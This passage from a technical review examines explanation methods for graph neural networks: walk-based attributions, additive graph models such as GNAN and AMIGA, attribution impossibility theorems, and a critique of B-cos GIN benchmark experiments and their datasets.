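They also used the scores to choose which nodes to add to an empty graph, aiming to raise the output quickly, and which to remove from a full graph, aiming to change the output little. GNN-GI's walks add up to the same node scores as feature times gradient, so comparing the two tests the effect of regrouping directly. Choosing nodes by walk totals did better than choosing them by node totals in 13 of 14 comparisons. On the synthetic graphs, the GIN's average output while adding nodes was 3.23 with walk totals,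 2.96 with node totals and 1.39 with random choices. GNN-LRP reached 3.92, and GNNExplainer, which had no exact sum, reached 3.81. Grouping by walks therefore helped, but the rule for dividing the output within each layer made a larger difference here.

Walks can't capture every joint effect. In the B-cos version of ethanol, every walk that starts at a carbon contributes zero, even though the carbons lower the logit through the multipliers.

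### Summing and searching many walks

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each atom can also pass a signal to itself, a molecule with 30 atoms and two neighbours per atom has 2,430 four-step walks. Under the same assumption, a graph with 119 nodes and 41 neighbours per node, which is close to the average in PATTERN, has about 8.8 million three-step walks.

*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) avoids listing individual walks when only the total for a subgraph is needed. Its algorithm works backwards from the readout and, at each layer, sums the contributions of walks that stay inside the subgraph before continuing. It can do this because a common factor can be taken out of a sum.

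Nodes 2 and 3 of the path can each reach two final nodes without leaving the pair, so each has a count of 2 after the first step back and 4 after the second. Multiplying the counts by the features gives −8 + 12 = 4, the same total as in the table. The amount of computation grows linearly with depth. In a dynamically linear network, deleting the other nodes and running the network forward with the stored multipliers gives the same number.

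Xiong and colleagues found that a nitro group and the carbon ring next to it made a strong joint contribution to the network's prediction that a molecule causes mutations. Chemical studies support this combination as a cause of mutations. The researchers' method can also include walks that leave the subgraph and return, giving them less weight for each step outside. Including these walks improved the ordering of nodes in the experiments.

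*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm for finding the most important individual walks. It also works backwards, but keeps only the best continuation at each point instead of adding up all of them. Because two negative factors make a positive product, the algorithm searches by absolute value and collects further walks until it has enough positive ones.

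The search is exact for walks through single units but only approximate for walks through nodes. A node walk combines many unit walks, and the strongest unit walk may not be part of the strongest node walk. For example, a node walk with two unit walks worth 3 each totals 6, so it is stronger than a node walk with a single unit walk worth 5. Xiong and colleagues approximate the node search by averaging over units, and report that the error was negligible in their experiments.

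### Graph models built to be additive

Another approach is to restrict the network so that its parts are easier to separate. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Network*, propose a model called GNAN that has no message-passing layers. It learns one function $f_k$ for each feature $k$ and one function $\rho$ of the distance between nodes. Its prediction for a graph, before any final conversion to a probability, is

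$$\sum_i \sum_j \frac{1}{n_i(\ell_{ij})}\,\rho\Big(\frac{1}{1+\ell_{ij}}\Big)\sum_k f_k(x_{jk}),$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the number of steps on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(\ell)$ is the number of nodes at distance $\ell$ from node $i$. A user can plot every function and see exactly how each feature enters the score. On a fixed graph, changing one feature changes the score only through that feature's own term, so the effect of zeroing is easy to read off. Deleting a node is still different, because it can alter the distances between the others.

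Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, object that GNAN's node scores don't separate a node's own contribution from its neighbours'. In their example, node $u$ has a feature score of 1 and its neighbour $v$ has 0. The distance function weights a node's own score by 1 and its neighbour's by 0.5. GNAN then reports an importance of 1 for $u$ and 0.5 for $v$, although both values come from $u$'s feature score.

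This is again the difference between readout nodes and source nodes. GNAN groups the terms by $i$, the node where the model collects them. Grouping them by the source node $j$ would give 1.5 to $u$ and 0 to $v$, with the same total. The dynamic-weight contributions already use source nodes, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. But even the 1.5 depends partly on $u$'s neighbour, because $u$ would score only 1 if it had none.

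Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also show that distances between nodes don't always capture a graph's structure. Six nodes can be arranged as a triangular prism or as two groups of three in which every node connects to all three nodes of the other group. In both graphs, each node has three others at distance one and two at distance two. Only the prism contains triangles, but GNAN scores the graphs identically if all nodes have the same features. A preprint version of the GNAN paper, *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (2024), suggests learning a separate distance function for each feature, which would not help because the distances are the same. A GIN, with or without B-cos units, can't distinguish these graphs either.

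Their other objection is that GNAN multiplies a feature score by a structural weight, which mixes the effects of the two. Dynamic weights have the same problem. In the path example, node 3's contribution of 15 is a feature of 3 times a weight of 5, and the product doesn't show how much is due to the feature and how much to the node's position.

Their own model, AMIGA, gives each node $v$ a score with three parts:

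$$z_v = F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v).$$

$x_v$ contains the node's features, and $c_v$ records how often the node occurs in certain motifs, small patterns of connected nodes that are unusually common in the training graphs. $F$ is the part due to features alone, $S$ is the part due to structure alone, and the product is their interaction. The graph's score is the sum of all $z_v$ plus a constant.

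The separation needs a reference point, because a product such as $(3 + x)(2 + u)$ contains effects of $x$ and $u$ alone as well as a joint effect. AMIGA measures each part from its average over the training data, giving every graph equal weight. Suppose the averages of $x$ and $u$ are 1 and 2. At $x = 3$ and $u = 5$, the product is 42, which splits into a constant of 16, a feature part of 8, a structural part of 12 and an interaction of 6. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this separation is unique for a given reference. A different reference would give different parts. The individual curves inside each part are not unique.

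For one molecule in a mutagenicity dataset, features contributed −0.70, structure 0.12 and interactions −2.25. Together with the constant of 0.67, these add up to the score of −2.16. Most of the interaction came from three bromine atoms in the same kind of motif. A single score per atom would not have shown this.

However, AMIGA's interactions are between a node's own features and its position, and its motifs don't record which elements they contain. It therefore can't pick out the two-atom molecule with both carbon and oxygen in the earlier toy task, because that molecule's score is always the average of the scores for carbon–carbon and oxygen–oxygen. GNAN has the same limitation. Both models are easier to decompose than a GIN partly because they leave out combinations that a GIN can learn.

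This may explain some of the loss in accuracy. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report that GNAN performs on par with ordinary GNNs, but a later comparison by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues is less favourable to it. The figures measure how well each model separates the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | GIN | GNAN | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.828 |
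| NCI1 | 0.868 | 0.651 | 0.768 |
| PROTEINS | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.733 |
| PTC-MR | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.574 |

AMIGA is a reasonable choice when the label depends on known small patterns and some loss of accuracy is acceptable in return for separate feature and structure effects. It doesn't predict the effects of deletions either, since removing a node changes how often its neighbours occur in motifs. The AMIGA paper warns against reading a motif's share as the effect of deleting the motif.

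### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many complete attributions can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes. The theorems cover methods that are linear and complete for every baseline, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

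They imagine a user who sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the input, such as rising or falling with that feature. In the worst case, the probabilities of choosing correctly under each behaviour add up to at most 1. A user who ignores the attribution and guesses does equally well.

Suppose a model has one feature, the input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the model returns $x$ near the input. Completeness makes the attribution equal to the output at 2 minus the output at 0. If the model returns 0 at the baseline, the attribution is 2. If it returns 5 there instead, the attribution is −3. Changing the function far from the input can therefore produce any attribution without changing the model's behavior near the input, which is what the user wants to know about.

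The proof needs two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. The theorem also extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but not to features that are only 0 or 1.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with suitable piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

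Bias-free ReLU and B-cos networks without edge features do not meet the richness condition because they return 0 at the zero baseline and doubling all node features doubles their output. With a single positive feature, such a network can only compute $ax$, so an attribution of $2a$ at $x = 2$ gives the slope exactly. The split by dynamic weights also falls outside the theorems because it is complete only for the zero baseline. In a B-cos network, the split also depends on how the network computes its function. Edge features can act as biases, so the argument from zero output does not apply to the B-cos GINE.

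Escaping the theorems doesn't make contributions good predictions of large changes. Suppose node one has the features (2, 0) and node two has (0, 1), and a bias-free network adds them to get $(a, b) = (2, 1)$. It then computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$

where $k$ is a trained number. The output is 1, and the contributions are 2 and −1, whatever $k$ is. If node one's features become zero, the output becomes $k$. It might stay at 1, fall to −10 or rise to 10, and the original contributions would be the same in each case.

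In a bias-free ReLU network, contributions do predict the effects of small changes, because the dynamic weights equal the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine reliably whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For a poorly aligned B-cos unit, contributions can fail to reveal even this sensitivity, as in the earlier example of a node with a contribution of zero.

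Attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed features by up to 10% of their range, and used the attributions to predict whether the output would rise and whether it was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley-based attributions performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. The experiments didn't include graphs or B-cos networks.

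Switching to another complete method may not help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, a 2025 paper on the axioms of attribution, argues that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs, which takes little computation for small graphs. For a molecule with 30 atoms, zeroing each atom in turn and then deleting each in turn takes 60 runs, and deleting every pair takes another 435. If deleting a pair changes the logit by more or less than the sum of the changes from deleting each atom alone, the network is using the two atoms in combination.

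## Testing the contributions against known causes

For most real predictions, no one knows which nodes should get the credit. Researchers therefore also test explanations on datasets whose labels they control, as McCloskey and colleagues did with their made-up chemical rules. Groß and colleagues compared B-cos contributions with other explanations on three such datasets, and the B-cos contributions came closest to the known causes on all three. It is harder to tell how much of this lead comes from the contributions themselves, because the comparison also changed the network and two of the datasets have flaws.

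### Three datasets and two scores

BA-2Motif consists of 1,000 artificial graphs with 24 nodes on average. Each graph has a random background and an attached five-node ring or house, which is the rationale. Groß and colleagues generated their own version of this dataset to have an exact list of the rationale nodes in every graph.

They also built 9,000 molecules by attaching a benzene ring with two identical halogen atoms to scaffolds from ZINC, a database of compounds. There are nine classes, one for each combination of halogen (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) and arrangement on the ring. The rationale, meaning the atoms that determine the class, is the ring and its halogens, which make up eight of the roughly 52 atoms in a molecule.

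In MNIST-75sp, the graphs of handwritten digits, the rationale is every patch that is not completely black.

Their main score, Jaccard@k, takes the $k$ nodes that an explanation ranks highest, where $k$ is the size of the rationale. If $S_k$ is this set and $G^*$ the rationale,

$$\text{Jaccard@}k = \frac{|S_k \cap G^*|}{|S_k \cup G^*|}.$$

Suppose the rationale is nodes 1 to 5 and the five highest-ranked nodes in the explanation are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. Four nodes are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. With three correct nodes, the score would be 3/7, or 0.43. Picking five of 24 nodes at random gives 0.13 on average.

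The second score, node AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen rationale node ranks above a randomly chosen other node. The example has 5 × 19 = 95 such pairs. If node 9 ranks fifth and node 5 sixth, only one pair is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.99. If node 5 ranks last, 19 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.80. Jaccard@k is 0.67 in both cases because it depends only on which nodes are in the top five.

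### The results

Groß and colleagues compared B-cos GINs with a conventional ReLU GIN of the same depth, width and readout structure, which they explained with GNNExplainer and with integrated gradients from a zero baseline. They also compared B-cos GINs with GSAT, a method that Miao, Liu and Li proposed in 2022. A GSAT network computes an attention score for every edge and uses these scores to weaken messages. During training, it adds random noise to the scores, and a penalty pulls them towards a preset value, so an edge should keep a high score only if it helps the classification. The scores serve as the explanation.

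The table gives averages over five training runs from different random starting values, with Jaccard@k first and AUROC in brackets.

| Method | BA-2Motif | Di-halo-benzene | MNIST-75sp | Milliseconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 (0.82) | 0.36 (0.69) | 0.34 (0.64) | 291–327 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 (0.89) | 0.83 (0.98) | 0.63 (0.92) | 61–78 |
| GSAT | 0.57 (0.80) | 0.48 (0.86) | 0.61 (0.86) | 0.4–0.7 |
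| B-cos | 0.84 (0.96) | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.6–1.2 |

A score of 0.84 on BA-2Motif is about what you would get if half the explanations were perfect and the other half had one wrong node each. On the molecules, 0.96 corresponds to one wrong atom in about one of every five or six molecules, and integrated gradients' score of 0.83 corresponds to one wrong atom in about three of every four. The B-cos scores varied little between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. GNNExplainer and integrated gradients varied much more on BA-2Motif, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12.

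At the measured rates, explaining a million of the benzene molecules one at a time would take about 20 minutes with B-cos, 20 hours with integrated gradients and 88 hours with GNNExplainer. GSAT is faster than B-cos because it needs no backward pass.

### What it costs in accuracy

Three other datasets have no known rationales, so Groß and colleagues used them only to compare predictions. In PATTERN, the network classifies the nodes of a dense artificial graph, while NCI1 and MolHIV contain real compounds. The table shows F1 scores.

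| Dataset | Conventional GIN | B-cos GIN | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-halo-benzene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PATTERN | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| NCI1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

B-cos lost accuracy on MolHIV and NCI1, the two collections of real compounds. Of the six datasets, these are the closest to the practical uses that motivate explanations in chemistry. Groß and colleagues write that B-cos and GSAT trail the conventional network there "by similar margins". That is roughly true on MolHIV, but on NCI1 the B-cos GIN lost 0.08 and GSAT only 0.02. Someone who screens compounds would have to decide whether a clearer explanation is worth more wrong predictions.

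The gain on MNIST-75sp may also be smaller than the table shows. In their results on explanation quality, Groß and colleagues give the conventional GIN an F1 of 0.89 or 0.90 on this dataset instead of 0.86, which would reduce the gain from 0.07 to 0.04 or 0.03. For the benzene molecules, they list an F1 of 1.00 next to GNNExplainer but 0.97 next to integrated gradients, although both methods are supposed to explain the same kind of network. They may have used different trained copies for the two methods, but they do not explain the differences.

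### Varying the exponent

Groß and colleagues also trained B-cos GINs with $B$ at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Raising $B$ from 1 to 2 improved the predictions' F1 on NCI1 from 0.581 to 0.703 and their AUROC on MolHIV from 0.752 to 0.791. Values above 2 made predictions on these real datasets slightly worse. But on the synthetic benchmarks, the explanations continued to agree more closely with the rationale, and their AUROC rose from about 0.95 at $B = 2$ to close to 1 at $B = 3$.

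This is better evidence for alignment than the main comparison, because every network in the series has the same kind of split and only the exponent differs. Part of the rise up to $B = 2$ may come from better predictions, since there is no reason to expect the contributions to match the rationale when the network misclassifies the graph. Better predictions are a less likely explanation for the rise from 2 to 3. If a network still predicts well at $B = 3$, its builder therefore has a reason to prefer 3 to the usual 2.

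They chose $B = 2$ as the most balanced setting in this series, so the explanation scores influenced the choice. They kept the default settings for GSAT's edge-selection component. This gave B-cos a small advantage, though $B = 3$ would have given it a larger one.

### The network and the explanation changed together

The B-cos contributions and the after-the-fact methods explained different networks, so the contributions may have scored higher because they are a better explanation, because a B-cos GIN is easier to explain by any method, or both.

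Böhle and colleagues separated these effects in their work on images. They ran all the explanation methods on the same B-cos network first and then ran the after-the-fact methods on the conventional network. In their grid test, the results for ResNet-50 were:

| Explanation | Network | Credit on the right image |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weights | B-cos | 90.2% |
| Integrated gradients | B-cos | 57.5% |
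| Integrated gradients | Conventional | 26.9% |

Of the 63.3-percentage-point difference, 30.6 points come from changing only the network and the other 32.7 from changing only the explanation. The pattern held for ten other image networks, where the two explanations of the same B-cos network differed by 26 to 49 points.

If graphs behave similarly, a large part of the lead in Jaccard@k comes from the network. That would be a good reason to build a B-cos GIN, but not to prefer its dynamic weights to its gradient. The comparison between the two is missing for BA-2Motif and MNIST-75sp, and would take only one ordinary backward pass per graph.

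The conventional GINs' readout values were another possible baseline and needed no extra computation. They split the logit by readout node, but they could still identify a pattern of neighbouring nodes well. *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) reports a related experiment on BA-2Motif in which class activation mapping, which also scores final node vectors, reached an AUROC of 0.91 on a GIN.

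GSAT and GNNExplainer were also at a disadvantage because they score edges, while the metrics rank nodes. An edge in the ring connects two rationale nodes, but the edge that joins the ring to the background touches only one. The node ranking depends on how one combines the scores of each node's edges, which Groß and colleagues do not describe.

GSAT may have been a weak baseline overall. Groß and colleagues could not reproduce its published accuracy on all datasets with their settings, and on PATTERN its F1 was 0.26 below that of the conventional GIN. They also list four message-passing layers for GSAT on graphs without edge features, but three for the B-cos and conventional GINs. The result shows that B-cos did better than this version of GSAT, but not necessarily better than GSAT at its best.

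### Did the networks use the intended cause?

A low Jaccard@k can mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly shows the network relying on something other than the rationale. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer warned of this in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes three ways that comparing an explanation with a rationale can fail: several patterns may determine the same label, the network may be a weak predictor that follows another rule, or a trivial method such as picking nodes at random may recover the rationale. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, also notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed cause.

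The average number of neighbours per node also separates the classes of BA-2Motif perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues found that in the usual version, this average is exactly 2 for every graph with a ring and 2.08 for every graph with a house. The house has one extra edge, and the backgrounds don't vary enough to obscure this difference.

The version that Groß and colleagues generated seems to have the same weakness. They report averages of 23.7 nodes and 48.4 edges, apparently counting each edge once in each direction. If every ring graph has as many edges as nodes, their edge counts would average 47.4. One extra edge in half the graphs, also counted twice, raises the overall average to the reported 48.4.

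Their node features make the rule especially easy to learn, because they consist of the number of neighbours. A network can ignore the edges, score every node as its number of neighbours minus 2.04, and add up the scores. For 24 nodes, this gives

$$48 - 24 \times 2.04 = -0.96 \quad\text{with a ring,} \qquad 50 - 24 \times 2.04 = 1.04 \quad\text{with a house.}$$

The sign of the total gives the class. This network's node contributions are exact, but the nodes with the most neighbours have the highest ones, and many of those nodes are in the background. A perfect explanation of this network would therefore have a low Jaccard@k.

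The score of 0.84 makes it unlikely that the B-cos GINs relied mainly on this rule. The ReLU GINs may have relied on it more, in which case their scores would understate how good their explanations were. Fontanesi and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. They trained a GIN on the same task with identical features for every node, so the network had to compute the number of neighbours itself. Integrated gradients then reached an AUROC of 1.0 for the five pattern nodes, compared with 0.89 in the experiment by Groß and colleagues. Another GNN in the same study, a graph echo state network, reached only 0.78, but its AUROC rose to 1.0 when Fontanesi and colleagues compared its explanations with the nodes that raise the average number of neighbours. Although both networks classified every graph correctly, they had learnt different rules.

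The rationale can also be larger than necessary. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that a network trained on houses predicted almost as reliably from the triangle or the square alone as from the whole house. If a network used only the triangle, an explanation that correctly ranked those three nodes first and then picked two background nodes would score only 0.43.

On MNIST-75sp, brightness is both a node feature and the definition of the rationale, so ranking patches by brightness gives a Jaccard@k of 1 without any network. B-cos contributions and integrated gradients both multiply features by weights, so a positive weight on brightness moves bright patches up the ranking. The edge scores from GSAT and GNNExplainer don't include this multiplication. Because B-cos and integrated gradients share the advantage, it can't explain why B-cos scored 0.28 higher, but it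 makes the absolute score of 0.91 less impressive.

Dark patches can also be relevant. A 3 differs from an 8 partly because of the gaps on its left side, and a good classifier might well use them. The complementary brightness feature was designed to let dark patches contribute, but the metric treats ranking them high as a mistake.

The benzene molecules are the best of the three tests. The node features show which halogen is present, but only the bonds show the arrangement, so a network needs both to identify all nine classes. Integrated gradients also had its best score on this test, which reduced the B-cos lead to 0.13. Even so, the rationale may include more than the network needs. When the halogens are on adjacent carbons, the path chlorine–carbon–carbon–chlorine already identifies the arrangement, so the other four carbons aren't needed. Because this model adds edge features to the messages,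 its node contributions, which scored 0.96, are the only ones of the three sets that don't add up to the logit.

### Checking whether a dataset needs the graph

Groß and colleagues drew on RINGS, a framework from *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025), when choosing their datasets. RINGS is used to assess whether the node features and the graph structure both contain information relevant to the task, and whether the two complement each other.

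To answer the first question, RINGS removes all edges, connects every pair of nodes, or shuffles the edges, then tunes and trains a model on the altered graphs. The features can be altered in the same way. If the results don't differ significantly from those on the original graphs, the altered part probably contained nothing that the model needed. For the second question, Coupette and colleagues compare the distances between nodes in the graph with the distances between their features. This requires no training or labels.

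Groß and colleagues mark all six datasets as meeting both conditions but report no such measurements. They also reword the first condition to require that a model that ignores the edges cannot solve the task. BA-2Motif seems to fail this version, because its features already contain all the edge information that the rule based on neighbour counts needs. MNIST-75sp may fail too, since its features give each patch's position and brightness. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) removed most of the edges from a similar set of digit graphs, fine-tuned a trained GNN on what remained, and found that it kept most of its accuracy. Training a model without edges on each dataset would show whether the dataset meets the reworded condition.

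*GraphFramEx*, an earlier evaluation framework, criticises GNN studies for drawing conclusions from a few inadequate synthetic datasets. Groß and colleagues use a broader selection than many, with chemistry and image datasets as well as artificial graphs, but it still lacks a real compound with a verified explanation.

### Agreement and faithfulness

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that both of their scores measure plausibility (agreement with a known rationale) rather than faithfulness to the model's computation. For B-cos networks, they regard faithfulness as "established by construction" because the split is exact, but an exact split doesn't show which nodes the prediction depends on.

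Removing the highest-ranked nodes and measuring the change in the output would test that dependence. Feng, Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on PolyGIN by shuffling node features. Groß and colleagues did not run such a test, but they list it as future work and recommend the approach of Amara and colleagues, which addresses a weakness of simple removal tests. A graph missing its most important edges may look unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction can change because the input is unusual rather than because the edges mattered.

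Amara and colleagues showed this on artificial graphs with a deliberately wrong ranking that put irrelevant edges first. Removing those edges still reduced the network's accuracy. After they fine-tuned the network on the reduced graphs, removing irrelevant edges no longer lowered accuracy, but removing relevant ones still lowered it a lot. They therefore test a ranking by removing a share of the top-ranked edges, fine-tuning the network and measuring how much accuracy it has lost.

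The results rank explanation methods quite differently from Jaccard@k. Integrated gradients did no better than random removal, while GNNExplainer and GSAT were competitive with the known rationales. In Groß and colleagues' experiments, however, integrated gradients were the strongest baseline on two of three datasets. Agreement with a rationale is therefore a poor guide to how a method will do in a removal test, and the B-cos contributions could rank high or low in one.

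The fine-tuned test often doesn't distinguish a good ranking from a random one. On every dataset but one, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the true rationale. Fine-tuning also changes the network. The test shows whether the remaining edges contain enough information to learn the task, but the original network might have used the removed edges even though others could replace them.

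The benzene molecules allow a test that avoids both problems. Replacing both chlorines with bromines, or moving one halogen to another ring carbon, turns a molecule into a valid member of a different class. The network has seen many such molecules in training, so it needs no fine-tuning. One could then check whether its logits change as expected, whether equally small changes to the scaffold leave them unchanged, and whether the contributions predict which changes affect the logits.

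Removal tests are also not a complete safeguard. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* shows that many networks of GSAT's general type, which generate their own explanations, can predict as accurately as possible while producing explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. It also shows that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this. B-cos contributions are less prone to this problem because they come from the same matrices as the prediction. But a node that acts only through the multipliers can still decide the outcome and get no credit, as the attention and gate examples showed.

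None of these tests measures whether the explanations help people. Groß and colleagues show example graphs but did no study with chemists or other users. For language models, *B-cos LM* reports that B-cos explanations did better than after-the-fact methods in both human and automatic evaluations.

### Repeating the experiments

Groß and colleagues did not release code with the preprint but promise to do so once it is accepted for publication. They specify the layers and their sizes and use a public library for the B-cos transform. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

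Anyone who tries to reproduce the experiments will have to guess at some details. According to the description of training, the learning rate halves when the validation score has not improved for 25 passes through the data, and training stops under the same condition. If both rules were applied as written, training would end as soon as the learning rate first dropped. The settings for GNNExplainer are also missing, which matters because Groß and colleagues say that methods of this kind need careful tuning.

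The most informative replication would train a B-cos GIN, a ReLU GIN without biases and an ordinary ReLU GIN on the benzene molecules, with the bonds encoded as nodes. It would then apply every suitable explanation method to each network.
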